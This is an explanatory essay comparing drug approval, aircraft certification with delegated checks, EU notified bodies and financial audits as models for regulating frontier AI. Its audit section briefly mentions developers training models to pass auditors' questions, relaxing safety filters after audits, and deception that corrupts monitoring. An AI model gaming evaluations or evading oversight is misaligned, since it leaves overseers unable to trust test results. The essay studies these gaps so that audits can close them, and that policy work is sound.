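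### Why testing and the power to refuse strengthen each other

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation. They define it as a regulator requiring a firm to test a product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and using the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. A city's limit on the number of taxis doesn't meet this definition because it requires no testing. A rule that firms must publish their test results doesn't meet it either, because firms may sell the product whatever the results show.

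The FDA can set standards for drug trials because it can refuse to approve a drug. A company that ignores the agency's views on how to run a trial may spend years gathering evidence that the agency will not accept. The trials also make a refusal easier to defend, since without them an official would have only the company's description and general suspicion to judge a drug by.

Requiring approval makes companies act on what they privately know about their own products. Suppose a drug would earn $1 billion if sold, and a trial would cost $100 million. If the company may sell the drug whatever the trial shows, and buyers cannot judge the evidence, the trial only reduces its profit. If approval depends on the trial, a company that sees a 30 percent chance of success will run it, because it expects to earn $300 million. A company that sees only a 5 percent chance expects to earn $50 million, less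 than the trial would cost, so it will drop the drug without applying for approval.

Carpenter and Ezell draw a similar conclusion from earlier mathematical models. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the firm would want for itself, so firms test more than they otherwise would. Most of the cost of approval comes from this testing rather than from the agency's decision.

The experiments also produce knowledge that companies have little reason to pay for. Doctors learn from a trial when to use a drug, rivals can use the results to develop similar ones, and the trial may show that a whole approach is mistaken, but the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. The AI Now Institute considers this production of knowledge one of the main lessons of drug regulation. The FDA requires companies to submit large amounts of internal documentation and releases much of it in a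 more usable form. It also publishes its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the company's. Doctors and insurers can use this information to reject a drug that the agency was too ready to approve.

The FDA long kept most of its rejection letters from the public. It began publishing them in large numbers in 2025, but appeared to have paused by November 2026 (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Publishing these letters can help other companies, and patients in their trials, avoid an idea that has already failed.

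Companies also have reason to behave well because they will need the regulator's approval again. Carpenter and Ezell point out that new drugs generally earn more than old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. If it hides a bad result to protect one product, reviewers may examine its later products more slowly and sceptically. This incentive is much weaker for a small company with a single drug, which may never submit another application.

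Drug approval also relies on some features of the drug industry. A molecule is a definite thing to approve, and a company must register it before testing it on people. Insurers generally won't pay for an unapproved drug, which makes a large secret market difficult to run. Reviewers often know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage. Legislators who propose approval for AI models would have to find substitutes for these features.

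### Drugs approved just before a deadline

By the late 1980s, companies and patients were complaining that FDA reviews took too long. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. It aimed to decide on most ordinary applications within twelve months and on urgent ones within six. Later agreements shortened the ordinary review to ten months, although for entirely new drugs the ten months now begin only after a sixty-day initial check. Before 1962, a company could sell a drug if the agency missed its deadline. The company must now wait for approval even if the deadline passes, but a missed deadline embarrasses the agency and could make the fees harder to renew.

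Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) that approvals had become concentrated in the weeks just before review deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, using a statistical method suited to rare events.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
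|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 1 percent of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 5 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. But few drugs had such problems, so the confidence intervals are very wide. The withdrawal figure is compatible with almost no difference and with a very large one.

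FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that correcting them weakened the result, but Carpenter and his colleagues maintained their conclusion. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used richer data and again linked approvals just before deadlines to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed that analysis too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. Lanthier and Nardinelli worked at the FDA, so they knew its data well but were also defending their employer.

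Deadlines could cause these problems if reviewers approve drugs they still doubt because time has run out. Alternatively, difficult drugs may take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often, but would have caused problems anyway. If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should do at least as badly. The 2008 comparison cannot test this because it grouped late approvals with early ones, which were presumably easier.

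Though not conclusive, the evidence is a reason to let reviewers extend a deadline when a serious safety question remains open. Kelsey in effect did this in 1960 by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete. Removing deadlines altogether could bring back the long waits that led Congress to act, and patients can die waiting for a good drug. Hiring more reviewers would relieve the pressure without making patients wait longer.

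### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA generally interpreted the 1962 law as requiring two successful trials, because it uses the plural "investigations". In 1997 Congress confirmed that the agency could accept one adequate and well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence. This exception became common. According to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, meaning a trial on which approval mainly rests.

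In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre that reviews vaccines and other biological products, announced that one pivotal trial would be the default for approval. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept that a second trial helps stop useless drugs from passing by luck. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that this protection matters less now that companies usually know how a drug works and can measure its effects in the body. A pivotal trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million and take years. They also note that two trials with the same bad design can both give the wrong answer, and think reviewers could examine a single trial more closely.

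Whether one trial is enough depends on how likely the drug was to work in the first place. Suppose a trial passes 80 percent of drugs that work and 2.5 percent of those that do not. If half of the drugs entering such trials work, about 3 percent of those that pass will be useless. If only a tenth work, about 22 percent will be. Requiring drugs to pass a second such trial would reduce the 22 percent to less than 1 percent, but it would also increase the share of working drugs that fail from 20 to 36 percent. The second trial would also take more money and time.

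Prasad and Makary's main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug approved in 2001 that improved survival enough to show in national cancer statistics. But hardly anyone would demand a second trial of such a drug. Whether to require one matters more when the benefit is modest and luck could explain the whole result. Prasad and Makary would still let the FDA require another trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear, when the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or when the first trial has a flaw.

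The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft issued in June, gives more detail. It offers companies two main ways to rely on one trial:

- An ordinary good trial can suffice if there is strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs already on the market.
- Without such evidence, the trial itself must be highly persuasive. It should cover a broad range of patients and measure something that matters to them, such as death or irreversible illness. Results from the earlier phases can then serve as confirmation.

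The FDA acknowledges in the draft that the usual statistical threshold may let through too many ineffective drugs when a drug was unlikely to work before the trial. The agency may also accept weaker statistical results when other evidence is strong. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the change may leave the agency having to justify asking for a second trial, where companies previously had to justify omitting one. The draft is not binding, and the legal standard is unchanged.

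Requiring only one trial also makes it more tempting for a company to gamble on a drug it knows is useless, because the drug still has a 1 in 40 chance of passing. If the trial costs $100 million, the gamble is profitable on average when an approved drug would earn more than $4 billion. If the company had to run two such trials at once and pass both, the drug would have to earn more than $320 billion, which no drug does. Confirmatory evidence can deter the gamble as well as a second trial would, but only if reviewers insist that it be strong.

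Prasad and Makary planned to combine the change with more data collection after approval. That would move some of the checks from before release to after it, and the four years between Makena's failed trial and its withdrawal show why this is risky. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials also objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

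Rare diseases may have too few patients for even one conventional trial. In February 2026 the agency proposed a separate approach for treatments tailored to particular genetic conditions, which relies more on evidence that the treatment corrects the known cause. In October it followed with a broader plan for rare-disease drugs, according to Jensen's (2026) *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*.

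### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would shorten the review of a completed application from about 10–12 months to one or two. Companies qualified by supporting national priorities, and experts from across the agency would review each drug as a group. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, nine companies received the first vouchers on October 16, 2025, and the agency granted the first approval on December 9.

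Companies could submit parts of an application early, so reviewers had more time than the headline figure. Even so, Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The deadline studies covered reviews with much longer limits, so they cannot show how dangerous such speed is. But if time pressure causes mistakes, a two-month review should cause more than a ten-month one.

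Makary left in May 2026, and by November the agency had awarded no more vouchers, leaving the total at 22. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) notes that the health department still described the pilot as ongoing. In July the acting commissioner had said that some policies Makary announced in journal articles were not official, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The one-trial article was not among those named, and the agency had already issued its draft guidance on the subject.

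The FDA is also short of staff. In November 2026 it had more than 1,000 open jobs, after a mass departure the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). In December it was again under an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, and some analysts expect no permanent one before the end of President Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The deadlines the agency agreed to in return for industry fees still apply, so each remaining reviewer has less time for each drug.

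## Certification with delegated checks, as with aircraft

An airliner has too many parts for officials to check them all, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets engineers employed by the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA writes the standards and keeps control of the certificates. Drug approval has no close equivalent, since the maker's staff produce the evidence but only officials judge it.

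Supporters think delegation can work because engineers agree on so much. Certification is a formal finding that a product meets standards fixed beforehand. An engineer checking landing gear can look up the load it must bear, so two competent engineers should reach the same answer whoever pays them, whereas a drug reviewer has to weigh benefits against side effects that differ for each drug. Knowledge also spreads quickly in aviation because investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can make every airline and manufacturer correct the same fault. On this view, officials are most useful when they keep the standards up to date and concentrate on what is new in a design.

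### Three certificates

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its maker normally needs a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. The type certificate takes the most work. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C CHG 7*, a manual for the agency's staff and the people who act for them, describes the procedure for it.

The company and the FAA first agree which rules apply. The aircraft must meet the standards in force on the date of the application, so the requirements do not keep changing while engineers are designing it. If the standards did not anticipate one of the aircraft's features, the FAA writes a special condition for it, usually after asking for public comment. The condition should require the same level of safety as the existing rules require of ordinary features, and no more. In the 1980s, for example, the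 agency wrote special conditions for small aeroplanes whose main structure was made of composite materials. These were no longer needed after 1993, when it added suitable requirements to the general standards.

Next, the FAA and the company agree how the company will show that it has met each rule. The options include a ground test, a flight test, a calculation or a comparison with a similar design that the FAA has already approved. The plan should be detailed enough that the results will prove compliance if everything in it succeeds. The FAA also decides which findings to make itself. It keeps the unusual ones and those most critical to safety, and may delegate the rest. It can review delegated findings later, but its staff do not tell the company in advance which ones.

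The company then carries out the plan. Before an official test, an inspector checks that the part matches its drawings, so that the results apply to the design being certified. The test plan sets out the procedure step by step, with pass and fail criteria. An FAA engineer, or someone the agency has authorised, watches the test. The company's pilots generally fly the aircraft first and report their results, and FAA pilots then repeat a selection of the flights. The aircraft also flies for at least 150 hours, or 300 if its engines are of a new type, to check that everything works reliably.

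The FAA grants the type certificate if it agrees that the aircraft meets every applicable rule and finds no unsafe feature. The second condition lets officials refuse a design that meets every written rule but is still dangerous.

For the production certificate, the company must show that its factory can reliably build copies of the approved design. The airworthiness certificate then covers a single aircraft. Under the FAA's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, an airworthiness approval certifies that an aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. This last check matters because an aircraft can leave the factory without matching its design. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts before the aircraft left the factory. The approved design included the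 bolts, so more work on the type certificate would not have prevented the accident.

### How unlikely a failure must be

Some standards are simple, such as a minimum aisle width. For systems such as flight controls and electrical power, the FAA instead requires possible failures to be rarer the worse their effects would be. The table gives the failure classes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last column applies each limit to an invented fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 90,000 hours before retirement, or 450 million hours in all.

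| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Expected number in the fleet's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 (1 in 100,000) | 4,500 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10^-7 (1 in 10 million) | 45 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 (1 in a billion) | 0.45 |

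Minor failures, which cause slight discomfort or a little extra work for the crew, may happen more often, and the maker does not have to calculate their probability.

The classes also account for harm to people outside the aircraft, such as ground crew. Bystanders under the flight path benefit too, because a crash that threatens them nearly always threatens the people on board. Airline passengers and third parties therefore want much the same thing from a regulator, which is not true of every dangerous product.

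Test flights before release cannot confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose that losing all control of the rudder would be catastrophic, and that a single control channel fails once in 100,000 hours. That is 10,000 times the target rate, and a channel ten times as reliable would still fail 1,000 times too often.

Now suppose the aircraft has two such channels, and either can work the rudder alone. On a five-hour flight, each has a 5 in 100,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

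(5 × 10^-5) × (5 × 10^-5) = 2.5 × 10^-9 per flight

Dividing by five hours gives 5 × 10^-10 per flight hour, half the permitted rate, so two fairly ordinary channels together meet a target that one very good channel could not.

This calculation assumes that both channels were working at take-off. If the second is a backup whose failure nobody would notice, and mechanics test it only every 1,000 flight hours, the chance that it has already failed when the crew need it may be as high as 1 in 100. The combined rate could then reach 10^-5 × 10^-2, or 10^-7, 100 times the limit. Testing the backup every ten hours would reduce the rate to about 10^-9. The FAA prefers a design that detects the failure by itself, and the maker must remove such hidden failures wherever practical.

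The channels must also be independent. If one failure in a thousand disabled both at once, such failures alone would disable both channels at a rate of 10^-8 per hour, ten times the limit. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, where 112 of the 296 people on board died. Engineers now look for anything that could disable several systems together, such as a fire, a shared sensor or the same mistake in two computer programs.

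The FAA does not rely on such calculations alone, because they can be wrong. It forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, even if the maker calculates that the failure is extremely unlikely. Engineers may be unable to test every possible state of complex software, so the maker can instead show that it used a disciplined process to find and correct errors. The process must be stricter where a fault would do more harm.

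The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. When British officials were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's rate of severe accidents from system failures to be lower than that, or below 10^-7 per hour. Checking the combined rate for every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10^-9 per hour. The FAA adopted the same approach in 1982. It says experience in service has shown the results to be acceptable, and it does not treat the figures as targets for the accident rate.

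Pilots are harder to include in the calculation because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on their mistakes. If the crew can be expected to recognise a warning, and the response would not overload them, the maker may assume that they will respond correctly. A precise-looking result can therefore depend on an unquantified assumption about people.

### How delegation works

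The American government has used private individuals to inspect aircraft since at least 1927. In the 1940s officials began appointing engineers, inspectors and pilots as designees, who could make certain findings on the government's behalf. In the 1950s they began delegating work to companies, starting with makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Several more schemes followed, each with its own rules.

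The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced the company schemes with a single one, usually known as ODA. The agency authorises a company, which then sets up a unit of two or more people to do the delegated work. For example, when the company's engineers have tested a new brake, a member of the unit reads their report and decides, as a representative of the FAA, whether the brake meets the standard. The company pays the unit's members, but while they do delegated work they must follow the FAA's policies, and the law treats them as independent of their employer.

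The FAA insisted that this was not self-certification. A company has no right to the delegated authority, and the agency can suspend or withdraw it at any time and for any reason. The agency stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and had its own inspectors issue them instead. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of this work, with the company and the agency issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

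The FAA had three main reasons for delegating more:

- **Volume.** Congress's auditors reported in 1993 that the agency's certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years, and the industry was still growing faster than the agency's resources.
- **Staff.** In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.
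- **Expertise.** A manufacturer's engineers know its designs well and work with the newest technology every day. An agency that duplicated every check would have to compete with the industry for the same specialists.

Manufacturers, who stood to save money, also wanted faster approvals. GAMA (2005), an association of aircraft makers, called the new scheme "a win-win situation for both the FAA and industry". Of the 36 people and organisations that commented on the proposal, 14 opposed it and 11 generally supported it. The opponents included United Airlines and two unions of FAA employees, which had members' jobs to protect. Some opponents wanted the agency to hire more inspectors instead, and others pointed to earlier problems with designees.

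The FAA replied that approvals by delegated companies had been as good as its own. The agency was judging a system it had built and depended on, so this is weaker evidence than an outside comparison. The argument about volume is stronger, because officials who tried to check everything with the staff they had would have less time for the few decisions that matter most. But this argument supports delegating only the routine checks.

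### Learning after certification

After certification, the maker must generally tell the FAA about any fault that could cause a serious problem, such as a fire or the loss of an engine, within 24 hours of confirming it. Airlines must report faults too. Pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA and receive some protection from punishment. Regulators can therefore learn from errors that hurt nobody.

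The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the FAA, investigates accidents. Its staff look for causes so that others can prevent a repeat, and courts may not use its reports as evidence in claims for damages. The separation matters because the regulator may have made a mistake, such as approving a bad design, and an FAA official investigating the crash might then have to blame a colleague.

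A regulator can still ignore an independent investigator. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilots landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the floor, but it had no power to order them, and the FAA let the manufacturer correct the door voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. Its floor collapsed too, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. Soon afterwards Congress removed the NTSB's last ties to the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. The board still can't order a change, but the department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal.

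When the FAA finds a danger that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, and nobody may fly the affected aircraft without complying. In November 2025 an engine separated from the wing of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and more than ten third parties on the ground. Four days later the FAA grounded all MD-11s until their operators had inspected them and made any necessary repairs.

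The system had also missed an earlier warning about the MD-11. The NTSB later reported that Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's maker, told airlines in 2011 that a part in the engine mounting had failed on three aircraft. Boeing had concluded at the time that such a failure would not endanger a flight.

### The accident record

Airline travel has become much safer. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of dying in an accident or attack, per passenger boarding, fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The total reduction was about 39-fold, even though the last period included both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

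The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board, excluding aircraft that were shot down. Two crashes in 2025 alone killed more people than that. In January, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. It was the first US passenger airline crash in almost sixteen years to kill more than one person. In June, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Because fatal accidents are so rare, one or two large crashes can greatly change a year's death toll, so averages over several years are more informative.

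Certification deserves only part of the credit for safer flying. If the British estimate from the 1960s was roughly right, failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of severe accidents, so eliminating them would have cut the accident rate by only about 10 percent. The risk of death has since fallen by more than 97 percent. Certification also covers structures and engines, which the estimate left out, but much of the improvement must have come from better training, flight simulators, air traffic control and weather forecasting. Devices that warn pilots of high ground or other aircraft also helped, but they are hard to assign to one cause, since engineers invented them, investigators recommended them, and regulators certified them and made airlines install them.

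Differences between countries also suggest that certification is only part of the explanation. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk was about 1 in 80 million in the safer groups of countries and far higher elsewhere. Airlines around the world fly many of the same certified models, so most of this gap probably comes from how people operate, maintain and supervise the aircraft.

There is no comparison group of countries that let airlines fly large aircraft without certification, so nobody can measure certification's effect directly. American officials were already relying on private designees when safety began to improve, and relied on them more as it continued to improve. Extensive delegation is therefore compatible with a very low accident rate, at least where standards are mature and people investigate every serious failure. But delegation may not have made flying safer, and it may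 not work as well in an industry without such standards and investigations.

### The 2020 reform

Congress changed the system after the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people and which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It kept delegation but put more limits on it:

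- The FAA may not delegate findings about an airliner's critical design features until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- The agency must approve the individual members of a company's ODA unit. Managers who interfere with the unit's work can face fines, and manufacturers' employees gained legal protection if they report safety problems.
- Makers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input.
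- Manufacturers must have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks across the company. The FAA completed the rule for this in 2024.

The first of these changes most directly addresses the weakness in the probability calculations. The Act also led the FAA to revise its guidance in 2024 to emphasise clear documentation of how systems can fail and how long pilots would take to respond. The analysis still includes no probability for pilots' errors, but officials can more easily see and challenge the maker's assumptions.

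The Act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners that lacked a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the 737 MAX lacked one and were still uncertified when the deadline arrived in December 2022. Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing make other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

The FAA has continued to move work from individual designees to companies. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), an article from the aviation trade association NATA, reports that the FAA's latest order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees because the agency finds organisations more efficient to manage.

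## Licensed private examiners, as with medical devices

The European Union relies on notified bodies to check medical devices. These are outside organisations that its member states license and supervise, whereas the engineers who check an airliner on the FAA's behalf work for its manufacturer. A pacemaker cannot go on sale in the EU until a notified body has certified it, and in most cases no government official examines it first.

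Supporters of this arrangement think governments lack the staff and speed to examine every product of a fast-changing industry. They want governments to set the standards, license private examiners and watch them closely. Private examiners can pay more than a public agency and hire quickly when demand rises. They also see products from many makers, so they may recognise a mistake that another maker has already made. A small public authority can supervise a few dozen examiners much more easily than hundreds of thousands of kinds of device.

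### How notified bodies work

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the national authority of the EU state where it is based. It must show that it has qualified staff, including its own clinical experts, and that it does not design, make or sell the devices it would examine. The authority and experts from other states and the European Commission inspect its offices. The state can then designate the organisation for the kinds of device it is competent to judge, unless another state or the Commission objects. The authority checks on it at least once a year and fully reassesses it every few years. About 50 organisations held designations in 2025.

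The amount of checking depends on the device's risk. Makers of the simplest devices, such as walking sticks, declare themselves that their products meet the rules. A company with a new pacemaker, which is in the highest risk class, must apply to a notified body, which it chooses and pays. Auditors visit the factory to see whether the company can make the device consistently and trace faults. Specialists read the technical file, which contains the design, the risk analysis, the test results and the clinical evidence. For a new implant, this evidence normally includes a study on patients. For a hearing aid, which is in a lower class, the notified body may read the files for only a sample of the maker's products.

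For the riskiest implants, the notified body must also send its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of experts that the Commission appoints. The notified body may certify the device against the panel's advice if it explains why. The certificate lasts up to five years. Auditors return at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

Several of these checks date from a 2017 regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Previously, each state designated notified bodies alone, and some bodies were less strict than others, so a maker could look for a lenient one. The EU tightened the rules after a French company, PIP, was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The regulation added the joint inspections and the expert panels, required more clinical evidence, and moved some products, including much medical software, into higher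 risk classes. A maker must now tell a notified body if another one has refused the same device. In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening some of the rules, including the five-year limit on certificates.

### What the audit of company accounts adds

A notified body grants or withholds a certificate, while accountants also report how thoroughly they have checked. In a full audit, they gather enough evidence to give "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to change a reader's decision. For a company with profits of $100 million, that might be about $5 million. In a cheaper review, they mainly question managers and compare figures, then give "limited assurance", which means only that they noticed nothing wrong.

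Accountants also have inspectors. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. This non-profit body writes standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. It found that in 39 percent of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Investors could not have discovered these failings from the auditors' reports.

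The 2002 law also limits the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An audit firm may no longer keep an audit client's books or design its accounting system. Independent directors, rather than managers, must appoint the auditor, and the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years.

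### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger role for private examiners. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Notified bodies apply the EU's rules, but these regulators would write their own detailed rules and develop their own methods of checking. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

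Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better and cheaper ways of checking, because a private regulator that invents one can win customers. A private regulator could also win customers by being lenient, so the proposal depends on the government's ability to measure outcomes.

Judging a private regulator by results is easier for common accidents than for rare disasters. Suppose a government allows one serious crash per 100 million miles, and the cars under one private regulator drive a billion miles a year. Cars at the limit would have about 10 serious crashes a year and cars twice as dangerous about 20, so officials would soon notice the difference. Now suppose the limit for an AI catastrophe is one in 100 years. Over five years, officials would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing a catastrophe if the risk was at the limit, and about a 10 percent chance if it was twice as high.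 They could learn almost nothing from five years without one. They would have to judge the private regulator by its methods instead, which takes the expertise that governments are assumed to lack.

### Auditing a frontier AI company

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine frontier AI developers under public oversight. The lead author, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Some co-authors work for organisations that might carry them out.

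They define a frontier AI audit as outsiders using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, an auditor might verify how much computing power a training run used, then evaluate whether the company followed its own policy when it released the model. The audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

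The paper recommends auditing the whole company because a correct finding about one product can still mislead. A developer might protect its public chatbot well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without its safeguards. A developer might also relax a safety filter the week after the auditors leave.

Borrowing from accountancy, the paper proposes four levels of assurance:

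| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through the interface that software developers use; some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; differences between written policy and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training records; minutes of decisions; staff in several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
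| 3. High | Several years | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the earliest first-level audits, though some other professions would not call a first-level check an audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the second level would be feasible by the middle of the year, and that the third and fourth might be feasible in 2027 if developers and others soon invested heavily in the necessary tools. Even at the second level, auditors assume that the company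 is not actively deceiving them.

The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the top two. Such audits would be far cheaper than a pivotal drug trial. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue.

Access may be harder to arrange than funding. Auditors need to test a model with its safeguards switched off, to learn what could happen if the safeguards failed. A leak of that version, or of the model's weights, could be dangerous. The paper suggests having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, much as companies show confidential records to a possible buyer. The auditors' questions also need to be kept from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass. If a company withholds information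 without good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

Auditors would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, such as a particular model version, and the findings would lapse if those conditions changed. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB to accredit auditors and inspect their work. They don't want governments to do most of the auditing, partly because governments struggle to keep specialist staff and partly because one institution would then hold too much power over AI.

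### Rules that already call for outside examiners

The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law signed in July is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The audits begin in 2028. Congress has not passed an equivalent law, though members have proposed bills on testing.

A yearly audit suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its risk management, but is less suitable for models, which a developer may update many times a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend also reviewing models after major releases and serious incidents, with automatic monitoring in between.

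The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require audits of how developers evaluate their models, according to Fortune (2026). But developers can show that they comply with the Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" should give outside evaluators free access for testing. They should also have independent evaluators test such a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. These evaluators have less power than a notified body, because they report their results but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

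American developers have made a looser promise. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

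### Anthropic's framework

In his essay on AI policy, Amodei calls for mandatory testing and the power to block releases, and names the FAA as a model for both. He says either a public agency or authorised private organisations could do the testing, and calls the second option a "regulatory markets" approach. His company's detailed proposal relies mainly on private evaluators at first, and its main enforcement option gives the government much less discretion than the FAA has.

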